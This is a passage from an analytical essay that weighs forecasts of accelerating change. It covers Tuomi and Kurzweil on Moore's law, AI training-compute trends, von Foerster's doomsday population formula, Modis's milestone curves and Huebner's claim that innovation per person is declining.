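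Tuomi converted the yearly price falls in such studies into halving times and concluded that the price of computing had not halved every 18 months. But he made the same mistake throughout these conversions. For example, a price that falls by 41% a year is at 59% of its starting level after one year and 35% after two, so it halves in about 16 months. Tuomi gave 24 months, which is how long something that grows by 41% a year takes to double.

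| Estimate | Yearly fall | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktops, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktops, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000, another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

By one estimate, the popular version of the law held in the late 1990s, but by another it failed badly in almost the same years. Tuomi's broader conclusion that the pace varied a great deal and that economists did not know how to measure it still holds after the correction.

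*Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*, a column by Virginia Postrel, explains why official US statistics may understate the fall in chip prices. Statisticians follow the listed price of each product. If a better chip comes out at the old price, they enter it as a new item, and the index misses the improvement. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel consider the official figures misleading for this reason. Others accept that chip prices did fall more slowly after the early 2000s.

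### Kurzweil's reply

In a sequel, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), Tuomi denied that the history of computing supported Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil's website had already announced a debate between Kurzweil and two critics, Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton, in *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003). Kurzweil published his reply, *Exponential Growth an Illusion?*, in September 2003.

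Kurzweil first answered that growth with a longer doubling time is still exponential. That is correct, and Tuomi's own transistor counts support it. But the dates of Kurzweil's forecasts depend on the doubling time, so they could still be wrong.

Kurzweil also objected to Tuomi's choice of measures. He cared about how much computing a given sum of money buys, which component counts and clock speeds only partly capture. *The Singularity Is Near* reports that clock speed doubled every 2.7 years, transistors on Intel's processors every 2 years and memory per dollar every 1.5 years, while the cost of a "transistor cycle", one transistor going through one clock cycle, halved every 1.1 years. The last figure shows the fastest improvement but is the least informative, because it fully counts every transistor in the on-chip memory that Tuomi complained about, even when that memory sits idle.

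A simpler comparison in the same book is more convincing. In 1967 MIT had an IBM 7094 that carried out a quarter of a million instructions a second and cost about $11 million in 2003 dollars. A notebook computer of 2004 carried out a billion a second and cost $2,000. Instructions per second per dollar therefore rose about 22 million times in 37 years, doubling every 18 months. Buyers benefit from the whole gain, even though some of it came from mass production rather than better chips.

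Kurzweil's most ambitious argument was that the trend began before the integrated circuit. He had plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines since 1900, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law described only the fifth of these technologies, so he expected a sixth to take over when the transistors on chips stopped shrinking. He also thought the doubling time had fallen from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year by 2001.

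In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus, the economist who later tested for a singularity in growth statistics, independently estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard. He also found that prices had fallen much faster than official statistics showed. This supports Kurzweil on the size of the change, but Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A single jump from a slow rate to a fast one can look like continuous acceleration when a smooth curve is fitted to it, and it is weak evidence that the next technology will improve even faster.

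Kling made a similar criticism. He used "Moore's Corollary" for the claim that the cost of computing halves every two years. Kurzweil needed the Corollary to hold long after Moore's law had expired. He named technologies that might succeed the chip but gave no reason why their costs should fall at the same rate. Economists consider it dangerous to forecast a series from its own past when the process behind it is changing. Vinge had based his 1993 dates on the hardware trend, but by 2005 he was giving programmers similar advice: "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated".

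In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil equated a human brain with 2 × 10^16 calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 for $2,000 performs about 10^14 standard 32-bit operations a second, but his forecast implies nearly 400 times as many for that price. Even the most generous count, which uses 4-bit numbers and skips many of the zeros, is about 12 times too low. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 reduces either gap by less than half.

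### Clock speeds stop rising

Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that a levelling-off of hardware curves in the early 2000s would be a sign that no singularity was coming, and one of those curves did level off.

Moore saw the problem coming in his speech of February 2003. Processors were giving off as much heat as a fairly bright light bulb, and he did not want a kilowatt in his laptop. The power a chip uses for switching follows a simple rule:

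power ∝ voltage² × clock speed

Engineers had long offset the extra power used by faster clocks by lowering the voltage. Going from 12 volts to 5, for example, cuts power use almost sixfold. But smaller transistors leak current even when they are off, and electrical noise sets a minimum voltage, which Moore suspected was around one volt. Once the voltage could hardly fall any further, increasing the clock speed mostly made the chip hotter.

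Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion cycles a second in November 2004. The company had just cancelled a version that would have reached 4 billion, and in 2005 it began selling processors with two cores, each able to run its own program. By November 2024, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6.2 billion in short bursts, about 60% more than the Pentium 4. If clock speed had kept doubling every 2.7 years, as in Kurzweil's list, it would have risen about 170-fold over those 20 years.

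The rule for power shows why two cores were attractive. If engineers lower both the voltage and the clock speed by 20%, a core uses 0.8³, or about 51%, of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do up to 60% more work, if the work can be divided between them.

Sandberg had described this kind of turn at the 1998 symposium. He imagined that the tiny components Moore's law called for in 2020 would not be ready until 2030. The forces behind the law might then weaken, he wrote, or push the industry towards massively parallel systems instead of more powerful single processors. The stall came about 15 years earlier than in his example, but it did push the industry towards parallel systems, as he had suggested it might.

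Heat caused the plateau, so it was not quite the sign that Vinge had meant, which was a plateau caused by a failure to automate chip design. Design software handled thousands of times more transistors. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, consists of two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. Compared with the Pentium 4, the number of transistors per piece has doubled every 25 or 26 months, although each piece is also several times larger. Moore's own version of the law, which counted larger chips as progress, has therefore held up well for more than fifty years.

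In his 2005 talk, Vinge conceded that some kinds of hardware, such as memory and other simple, large structures, might keep improving after others levelled off. AI chips fit that description, since they repeat the same arithmetic unit thousands of times. Neural networks need huge numbers of independent multiplications, so they gained far more from parallel chips than most older software did.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

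The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). That is a doubling every 5.2 months, far faster than any version of Moore's law.

Most of this growth comes from spending. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the performance of AI chips was rising by about 43% a year and their performance per dollar by about 30%. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, spending has to rise about 3.8-fold for computing to grow fivefold. Cheaper computing then accounts for only about a sixth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Company accounts are consistent with this, although they cover running models as well as training them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold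 at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

At 30% a year, performance per dollar doubles about every 32 months and would rise about 2,600-fold in 30 years. This is much closer to the thousandfold growth from a three-year doubling time than to the million-fold growth from the popular version of Moore's law. Recent computing prices therefore fit Tuomi's scepticism better than Kurzweil's forecast.

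Even the improvement in chips has several sources. The B200 carries out about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100 of 2022, but it has two large pieces of silicon instead of one and draws about 1,000 watts instead of 700. Unlike the H100, it can also work with 4-bit numbers, which makes it four times as fast as it is with 16-bit numbers. Models can often run on 4-bit numbers, so the gain is useful, but comparing the B200's 4-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed gives a ninefold improvement that comes partly from the lower precision. Tuomi made the same objection to people who counted instructions without considering how many bits each one handled.

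The world's supply of chips also limits how long this can last. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of the largest training runs. The share of the world's supply used by those runs therefore doubles every year. If the largest run used 1% of the supply, the largest run less than seven years later would need all of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, and that their growth could then slow to the pace of total production. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

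Tuomi had predicted this kind of limit too early. He observed that exponential growth usually ends "when it starts to matter". In 2002, he thought the chip industry was about to reach that point, as computing grew beyond a couple of percent of national economies. Moore joked about the same limit in a speech the following year. He had once extended the curves for the industry's revenue and for world output, and they crossed in 2017.

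## Modis and the choice between an exponential and an S-curve

The best-known case of a growth curve extended to an absurd result is older than Moore's law. In a November 1960 article in *Science*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population over two thousand years. When they extended the curve, it showed the population becoming infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

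At the 1998 symposium on Vinge's ideas, Chislenko used the population curve to warn about forecasts based on computer speed. In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis used the history of the universe to ask whether change in general was heading for infinity or about to slow down.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until food runs short, and then their numbers level off in an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population might find better ways to feed and protect its members, and so grow faster. They let the growth rate rise roughly in proportion to the population, which produces a hyperbola. Their best fit was

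N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the date in years. On this curve the population doubles roughly every time the years remaining halve. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7% on average, and the final date had an error margin of five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. It was von Foerster's birthday.

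| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Mid-1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 1 July 2026 | about 470 billion | 8.3 billion |

The last actual figure is a projection from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). For about three decades the population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still slightly above the prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday. According to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), the formula stopped working in the 1990s.

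The cause of the failure was visible much earlier. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year and fell below 1% by 2020. The formula gives growth of only 1.6% in 1963, but 3.8% in 2000 and 265% in the middle of 2026. At that rate, every female on Earth, infants included, would have to bear about five children a year. Growth slowed because people in one country after another chose to have fewer children after medicine and sanitation had cut death rates, not because of famine or lack of space. A larger population no longer grew faster, so the assumption behind the formula was wrong, although the formula had matched the data for two thousand years.

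Von Foerster probably did not believe his own date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, calls the article tongue-in-cheek and points to its suggestion that society would find a way to regulate its numbers. But the article also made a serious-looking argument for the date, claiming that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years by applying the same formula to the data of his time. Such stability shows only that the old pattern has lasted so far. The formula's general shape also did not determine the date well. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a doomsday around 2100, with a slightly different exponent, fits reasonably well too.

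Chislenko wrote that people had first watched the population explosion, and when that slowed they plotted energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He thought it natural to pay most attention to whatever is "just about to peak", because it is the most exciting trend of the moment, and to see all of history as a preparation for it. He compared such projections to working out when his son would be as tall as a giraffe if the boy kept doubling his height every five years. This is a good reason to be suspicious of how forecasters choose their curves, but it doesn't help predict when a trend will peak. Clock speeds stopped rising about six years after he wrote, but the amount of computing a dollar buys has kept growing.

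### Twenty-eight milestones and two curves

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) tried to measure change as a whole rather than follow one fashionable quantity. He started from the impression that great turning points have come closer together over time. To reduce the influence of his own opinions, he gathered thirteen lists of major events, with 302 dates in all. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, one from the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and one by Modis himself.

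Modis sorted the dates into periods that get longer further back in time, and found that the dates formed clusters. He treated each cluster as one milestone, which left 28. The first is the big bang, and the last, dated 1995, combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

Nobody has an agreed way to measure complexity, so Modis derived one from the dates. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, then

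complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

A milestone therefore adds twice as much complexity if the next one comes after 50 years than if it comes after 100. The last milestone has no value yet because the next one has not occurred, so there are 27 values to fit.

Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the data, using each milestone's position in the list in place of its date. Under the exponential, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, without end. Under the logistic, total complexity follows an S-curve, so the amount each milestone adds rises, peaks at the midpoint and then falls. The best logistic fit put the midpoint at position 27.89, or about 1990, so the rate of change would already have peaked when the paper came out.

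The constants he published make it possible to work out what gap each curve implies between the most recent milestones, in years:

| From | To | Actual gap | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and scientific method | Steam engine | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| Steam engine | Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 61 | 62 |
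| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | Internet, human genome | 45 | 29 | 42 |

Modis reported confidence levels of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. Each is the chance that, if that curve were the true one, random error would make the data miss it by at least as much as they did. The two figures are not odds of seven to three, and they add up to 100% only by coincidence. Neither is low enough to reject its curve. Comparing the two misfits directly favors the logistic more strongly, but the result depends on the error margins. Modis had too few entries to calculate margins for milestones of the last hundred years, so he gave them the average margin, which he called an arbitrary choice.

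Among these recent gaps, the logistic does clearly better only in the last row, which depends on when the internet began. Many historians would date it to 1983, when its computers adopted the communication rules they still use. The gap would then be 33 years, closer to the exponential's 29 than to the logistic's 42. Of the other twelve lists, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century. It compresses the history of the universe into one year, so each second represents about 475 years, too long to separate the transistor from the internet. The only recent gap that clearly favors the logistic therefore comes from the list Modis wrote himself.

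Modis also applied the method to thirteen transitions from Richard Coren's book on evolution. This time the logistic peaked around 1860. He called the agreement with 1990 exceptionally good, though fortuitous. The 130-year difference is tiny compared with the age of the universe but longer than the period that singularity forecasts cover.

### Infinity by 2020

On the exponential curve, the gaps after the internet are 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, each one the previous gap divided by about 2.13. Infinitely many such gaps have a finite sum:

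13.4 + 6.3 + 3.0 + 1.4 + … = 13.4 / (1 − 1/2.13) ≈ 25 years

Counting from 1995, all the change that will ever happen would have happened by about 2020.

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2008 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2019 | 2270 |
| All the rest | by 2020 | over billions of years |

In his 2002 article, Modis counted from 2000 instead of from the last milestone. This put the logistic's next milestone in 2038 and the end of the exponential's milestones by 2026. By his own definition, the gap before the next milestone starts at the last one, and in later work he counted from 1995.

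Modis called the first curve exponential, but it is exponential only in the milestone number. As a function of time, it is a hyperbola like von Foerster's, because each new milestone takes up the same fraction of the time left before a final date. He left out ordinary exponential growth in time, in which the gaps between milestones keep shrinking but there is no final date. The arrival of 2020 without infinitely many milestones therefore rules out one hyperbola, but it does not show that change has followed an S-curve.

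Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that change was accelerating towards a singularity in 2045. Modis was one of five editors whose journal asked them to review the book. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complained that Kurzweil had counted fifteen independent sources when one of them was the average of thirteen others. He also criticised his own data. He had supplied the dates for one list himself, and another list was a biology professor's class assignment from the internet. He wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

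This criticism of Kurzweil was fair, but it undermines the S-curve just as much. It also led Modis to a looser forecast in the review, where he expected the next milestone 13.4 to 38 years after 1995, or between 2008 and 2033. He thought milestones would start to become less frequent between 2006 and 2045, although his 2002 fit had placed that turning point around 1990.

Modis (2012) was more confident again in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He argued that people had recognized the internet's importance while it was spreading, and nuclear energy's even earlier, yet nobody could name an obvious candidate for the milestone due in about 2009. He therefore expected the next one around 2033. He repeated the argument in a 2022 paper on entropy and complexity, writing that the exponential would have brought five new milestones by then but none had appeared. He kept 2033 and 2078 as the dates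 of the next two.

### AI as the milestone of 2023

Four years later, Modis (2026) identified one in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, which uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, from the control of fire to AI, big data and social media. He dates the last milestone to 2023, 15 years after the exponential forecast and ten years before the logistic forecast. The logistic forecast was closer, but it implied a gap of 38 years after the internet, and the actual gap was 28.

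Modis does not discuss the missed date in the new paper. He fits a new logistic to the gaps in the shorter list, and the curve again matches well. Its midpoint is at position 13.71, just before AI at number 14. In 2002 the midpoint was at 27.89, just before the internet at number 28. Both fits put the peak within one milestone of the latest data. The peak has moved from about 1990 to about 2015, a shift of 25 years in the 24 years between the papers.

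Modis's predicted peak keeps moving later as time passes, which makes it a weak forecast. By his own measure, change was still speeding up when he wrote. In his new list, the two gaps leading up to the internet are 46 years each, and the gap between the internet and AI is the shortest of all, at 28 years. The decline he predicts appears only in the extrapolated part of his curve.

The date for AI also depends on which event counts as the milestone. Dating modern AI to the AlexNet network of 2012 gives a gap of 17 years and puts the milestone four years after the exponential's date and 21 years before the logistic's. If the milestone is instead machines taking over AI research, it may not have happened yet.

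Modis expects the next milestone around 2050 and suggests that it will combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects it to add less complexity than AI did. The forecast will be hard to test because he has not specified what would count as an earlier milestone. If AI systems were designing their successors without human help by 2030, a later historian could call that a new milestone, which would make the forecast 20 years late, or could count it as part of the 2023 milestone.

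The new paper also offers a physical reason to expect a peak. Cream sitting on top of coffee is simple to describe, and so is the even mixture at the end, but the swirls in between are complicated. Modis argues that complexity behaves like the rate at which entropy, roughly disorder, increases. Since entropy rises along an S-curve towards its maximum, complexity should rise and then fall. He accepts that the relation doesn't hold rigorously in every case. The analogy makes an eventual peak plausible, but it doesn't show when a civilisation would reach one, since a civilisation, unlike a cup of coffee, receives a constant supply of new energy.

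Modis also draws support from world population, whose yearly increase peaked in 1997 on his fitted curve. The complexity curve has the same bell shape about 23 to 25 years later, and he suggests that newborns need about that long to grow up and start contributing. But almost any two curves with a single hump will match reasonably well if someone is free to shift and rescale one of them, and Modis acknowledges that the match does not prove a cause.

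### Equal importance and fading memory

These calculations depend mostly on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. It turns a list of dates into a measure of complexity, even though no one has measured the complexity of any milestone. It also has odd consequences. In the list of 28, about 1.9 billion years separate the origin of life from the next milestone, and 45 years separate the transistor from the internet. By the formula, the milestone that includes DNA and the transistor added some 42 million times as much complexity as the one that includes the origin of life.

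Modis defended the assumption by arguing that a list of only the greatest events should contain events of broadly similar weight. This is reasonable as a rough guide, and moderate errors in weight hardly matter when the gaps range from billions of years to decades. But they matter for recent milestones, because the choice of curve depends on whether a gap counts as 29 years or 42. If the 1950 milestone were 50% more important than the others, it would add 50% more complexity, which would put it close to the exponential.

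A more basic objection is that the crowding of milestones may not be real. In an "afterthought" to his 2012 chapter, Modis wrote that a woman had told him to include Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He conceded that the whole exponential pattern could exist only because people know more about recent events and forget most of the older ones.

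If historians remember one great event from about 10 years ago, one from 20, one from 40, one from 80 and so on, the gaps between events will halve towards the present, and a curve through them will reach infinity at the date of writing. A historian with the same habits in 1800 would have found the same pattern and dated the singularity to 1800. If memory produces the pattern, neither the exponential nor the logistic describes how the world has changed. Modis raised this point as devil's advocate, but it may be the strongest objection to his method, and it applies equally to Kurzweil's use of the data.

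### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Besides his argument from milestones, Modis argued that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Even if that is true, a forecaster needs to know how high the curve will go, and the early data contain very little information about that.

Every S-curve starts out close to an exponential. When it has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, that exponential lies above it by p/(1 − p). Modis tabulates this difference in his 2012 chapter, and the formula extends his table to earlier stages:

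| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 13% | 15% | about 8-fold |
| 25% | 33% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

If measurements are accurate to about 5%, the first three rows look the same. The ceiling could be 20 times the present level or a thousand times, and the data would fit either. Modis thought most readers would accept a 15% difference as clear. In practice, the difference takes longer to notice because nobody knows the original exponential in advance. A forecaster has to fit one to the data, and the fitting hides part of the difference. In his example of US oil, an exponential fitted cumulative output from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did, although by 1951 that output had reached around 20% of the ceiling he later estimated.

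World population is an even clearer example, because Modis fitted it twice. Data for the twentieth century gave an S-curve that levels off at about 9 billion. Data at 50-year intervals since the time of Christ gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as high. He estimated the error on the larger figure at up to 75% either way, so the ceiling could be as low as about 440 billion, which is still far above the 9 billion from the better data. The lower ceiling is much more realistic, though probably still too low. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

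S-curves can forecast well when the data extend further up the curve. Using figures up to 1988, Modis predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths in the 1990s, when many people feared a catastrophe. His 2012 chapter shows the share levelling off near that figure by 1995, before better drugs brought it down. By 1988, AIDS already caused roughly 1% of US deaths, so the curve was close to its midpoint.

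His forecasts for technology did worse, even with fairly late data. He wrote in 2012 that internet use in the US had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans now use the internet. He forecast a temporary ceiling of 33% for countries outside the US and the European Union, while about three-quarters of the world's people are online today. He also expected US output growth to slow progressively from 2013. Output has since grown by roughly 2.5% a year after inflation, so the yearly increase has become larger in absolute terms.

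Modis allowed for at most an eightfold rise in the number of transistors on a chip. The newest processor in his graph, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion. Each piece of silicon in Nvidia's B200 has 104 billion.

Modis also tried to estimate ceilings without fitting a curve. Kurzweil had written that technology was near the "knee" of its exponential, where growth starts to look explosive. A pure exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. Modis took the word to mean the point at which a trend begins to seriously affect society. In his 2006 review, he concluded from three examples that trends reach this point at 3–28% of their ceiling, so less than a hundredfold growth remains. By 2012 he had narrowed the range to 7–13%, which leaves at most about 14-fold growth.

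The result depends on where one puts the knee. For world population, Modis first suggested 1950, at 28% of the ceiling, and then the mid-seventeenth century, at 8%. Computing is a good counterexample to the rule, because personal computers were already changing offices in the 1980s, and the computing a dollar buys has since risen far more than a hundredfold.

### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves

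Kurzweil replied that Modis had refuted a claim he never made. In his response in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the book that contained Modis's chapter, he repeated that under his law each technology could follow its own S-curve, and that the law concerned only the price and capacity of information technology as a whole. New technologies had replaced old ones at least four times in computing, and he expected three-dimensional chips to be next. He wrote that car accidents, AIDS and GDP were irrelevant, and that the number of internet users was bound to level off because the population is limited. He accepted that the laws of physics ultimately limit computing, but calculated that the limit was trillions of times above the present level.

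The reply is convincing about the examples, and it exposes a weakness in the one that fitted Modis's theory best. US oil production fell for decades after 1970, as an S-curve requires, but then more than doubled between 2008 and 2024 when companies started a new curve by learning to extract oil from shale. But four successful replacements in computing don't guarantee a fifth, let alone one that arrives on time or improves at the same rate.

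Modis had anticipated this answer in his chapter, where he argued that a series of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off too. The small curves should last longest around the middle of the large one and become shorter towards its end. A worker who loads computers onto lorries and sees the names on the boxes change three times as often as before could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

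He applied this to Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had lasted longer than any version before it, and the next two had lasted little more than half as long, so he put XP at the midpoint and expected the series to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, about a year longer than XP, so the supposed midpoint moved, as it had with the milestones. The ceiling of the larger curve is as hard to estimate in advance as the ceilings of the smaller ones.

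In his comment on Modis in the same book, Vinge asked what level of computation and software is sufficient for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would reach it. Growth could eventually stop without ruling out his singularity, as long as it passed that level first. If growth stopped after another tenfold increase, Kurzweil's forecasts for the middle of the century would be wrong. Vinge's singularity might also be prevented, depending on how far the computers and software of 2012 were from superhuman intelligence, which Modis did not estimate.

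## Huebner's claim that innovation was already in decline

Modis thought the world was at or near the peak of its rate of change. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that the peak had passed more than a century earlier. Huebner developed navigation technology for the US Navy at China Lake, California, and did this research independently. He told New Scientist that promised advances kept arriving later than predicted, and that he had wondered whether technology has a limit (Adler, 2005, *Entering a dark age of innovation*).

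Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, distinguished between physical and economic limits on technology. Perpetual motion machines, for example, are physically impossible. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, but it would never pay for itself. Huebner thought people would reach the economic limit first, and estimated that technology was already 85% of the way there.

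### Seven thousand events and a bell curve

Huebner started from a list of 8,583 important events in *The History of Science and Technology*, a 2004 reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He kept the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by the world's population. He called the result the rate of innovation.

In a world without a limit, he reasoned, this rate should rise exponentially, because every new technology gives people more to build on. In a world with a limit it should rise, peak halfway and sink back towards zero, tracing a bell curve. He adjusted the curve for population growth, so that a larger population makes the peak higher and narrower. His best fit to the years 1453 to 2003 was

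I = 15.11 · P^0.3078 · exp(−0.00001732 · [P^0.3078 · (t − 1832)]²)

where I is the number of important developments a year per billion people, P is the population in billions and t is the year. The formula gives these values:

| Year | Population (billions) | Developments per billion people | Developments in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
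| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 23 |

The rate per person peaks in 1873. In 2024 it falls below three developments per billion people per year, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Huebner told Adler that he was not predicting a return to those times. As the last column shows, the same rate produces more developments in a larger population. Three per billion meant about one important development a year in the medieval world, which had roughly 300 million people, and means 23 a year in 2024.

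Huebner defined the level of technology in a given year as the share of all developments under the curve, past and future, that had happened by then. This gave 85% in 2004, 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. On these figures, only about 1,300 important developments remained for the rest of history. But he had no separate evidence for the total number of developments, which follows from the assumption that innovation falls along the same kind of curve as it rose. The total therefore has the same weakness as the ceilings Modis fitted to his S-curves.

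### What dividing by population conceals

Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but he claimed that population had grown faster than the number of innovations. On his curve, the yearly number of developments nearly doubled between 1873 and 1980, while the number per person fell.

Huebner's test also can't show that innovation has a limit, because the rate per person can fall without one. For comparison, Huebner fitted an exponential curve to the cumulative number of developments up to 1873. The curve grows by 0.7% a year, doubling about once a century, and never levels off. The world's population grew 3.8-fold during the twentieth century, so if yearly innovations had followed the curve and doubled, the rate per person would still have fallen by nearly half.

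The exponential and the bell curve are also hard to tell apart by their cumulative totals. By 2004 the exponential's total is only about 6% higher. The yearly numbers differ more, at roughly 55 for the exponential and 34 for the bell curve, but that difference depends on how completely the book covers the last few decades.

Another difficulty is that most population growth took place in countries that contributed few of the listed events. Modis (2005) argued in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that the people who produce innovations were a shrinking share of humanity. Europe, the United States and Canada had about 30% of the world's population in 1900 and about 17% in 2000. If every event in the book had come from those places, Huebner's curve would imply that their rate per person fell by about a third over the century, compared with more than three-fifths for the world. This population shift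 therefore explains much of the decline, but probably not all of it.

### One book's list of events

Kurzweil told Adler that the list of events was arbitrary and could not measure innovation. The objection is reasonable, although Kurzweil's own forthcoming book used lists of milestones to argue for acceleration. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, and noted that only some of them had grown exponentially. He also expected machines that build products atom by atom to take technology well above Huebner's curve. He said this would take many years of research, and 21 years later nobody has built a desktop version of such a machine.

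John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a think tank, accepted Huebner's findings but thought they missed progress that people no longer notice. A modern car looks like a car of decades ago, but computers helped to design it, schedule its parts and run the factory. Huebner answered that if historians of technology don't notice an innovation, it is probably minor. That may be true of a single improvement to a factory's software, but it is much less convincing for thousands of them, which together can change an industry without giving a historian any one event to list.

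Recent innovations are also harder to count, because historians need time to learn which ones mattered. Bunch and Hellemans published their book in 2004, and Huebner used its entries up to 2003, so an innovation of 1995 that became important in 2010 was unlikely to be included. On the other hand, the book lists 37 space shuttle missions or related events between 1981 and 2003. Huebner thought such entries made his estimate cautious, because most of them were small improvements to an existing technology. They make up about 4% of the developments his curve gives for those years, so removing them would change little. But his count gives the fifteenth shuttle flight the same weight as the transistor, which makes it too crude to show that technology is 85% complete.

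Huebner's series agrees with at least one other list. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley compared the series in 2012 with the numbers in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and found a correlation of 0.865. This is good evidence that Bunch and Hellemans did not choose their events at random. But Murray's survey stops in 1950, so it can't confirm the steepest part of the decline.

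In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) counted far more innovations than Huebner and found a different pattern. They used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from English Wikipedia, stopping at 1999 because its coverage of later ones might still be incomplete. In the United States, innovations per person rose steadily for more than two centuries. Britain's rate stagnated after the first Industrial Revolution, and the rates in Germany and France fell after the Second World War.

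A worldwide limit on technology should have held back Americans as well as Germans, so this pattern counts against Huebner's explanation. It fits better with the centre of innovation moving from one country to another. Wikipedia has its own bias, since its editors may write about recent software and gadgets that a printed history would leave out. Buera and colleagues checked their counts against patent applications from 1970 to 1999 and found that the two agreed well across countries, but this does not show that the counts are comparable across centuries.

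### US patents after 1999

Huebner used US patents as a second measure because the patent office counts them exactly and because the US population excludes poor countries with fast-growing populations. Patents to US residents, divided by the US population, peaked in 1916. His last data point was the average for 1990 to 1999. He noticed an upswing in that decade, but thought the series still looked more like a bell curve than an exponential.

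Smart looked up later figures and found that patents per person were back to 95% of a peak he placed in 1914. Readers quoted his review in stbalbach's *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, repeated the 95% figure and put the rate for 1999 at 75% of the peak.

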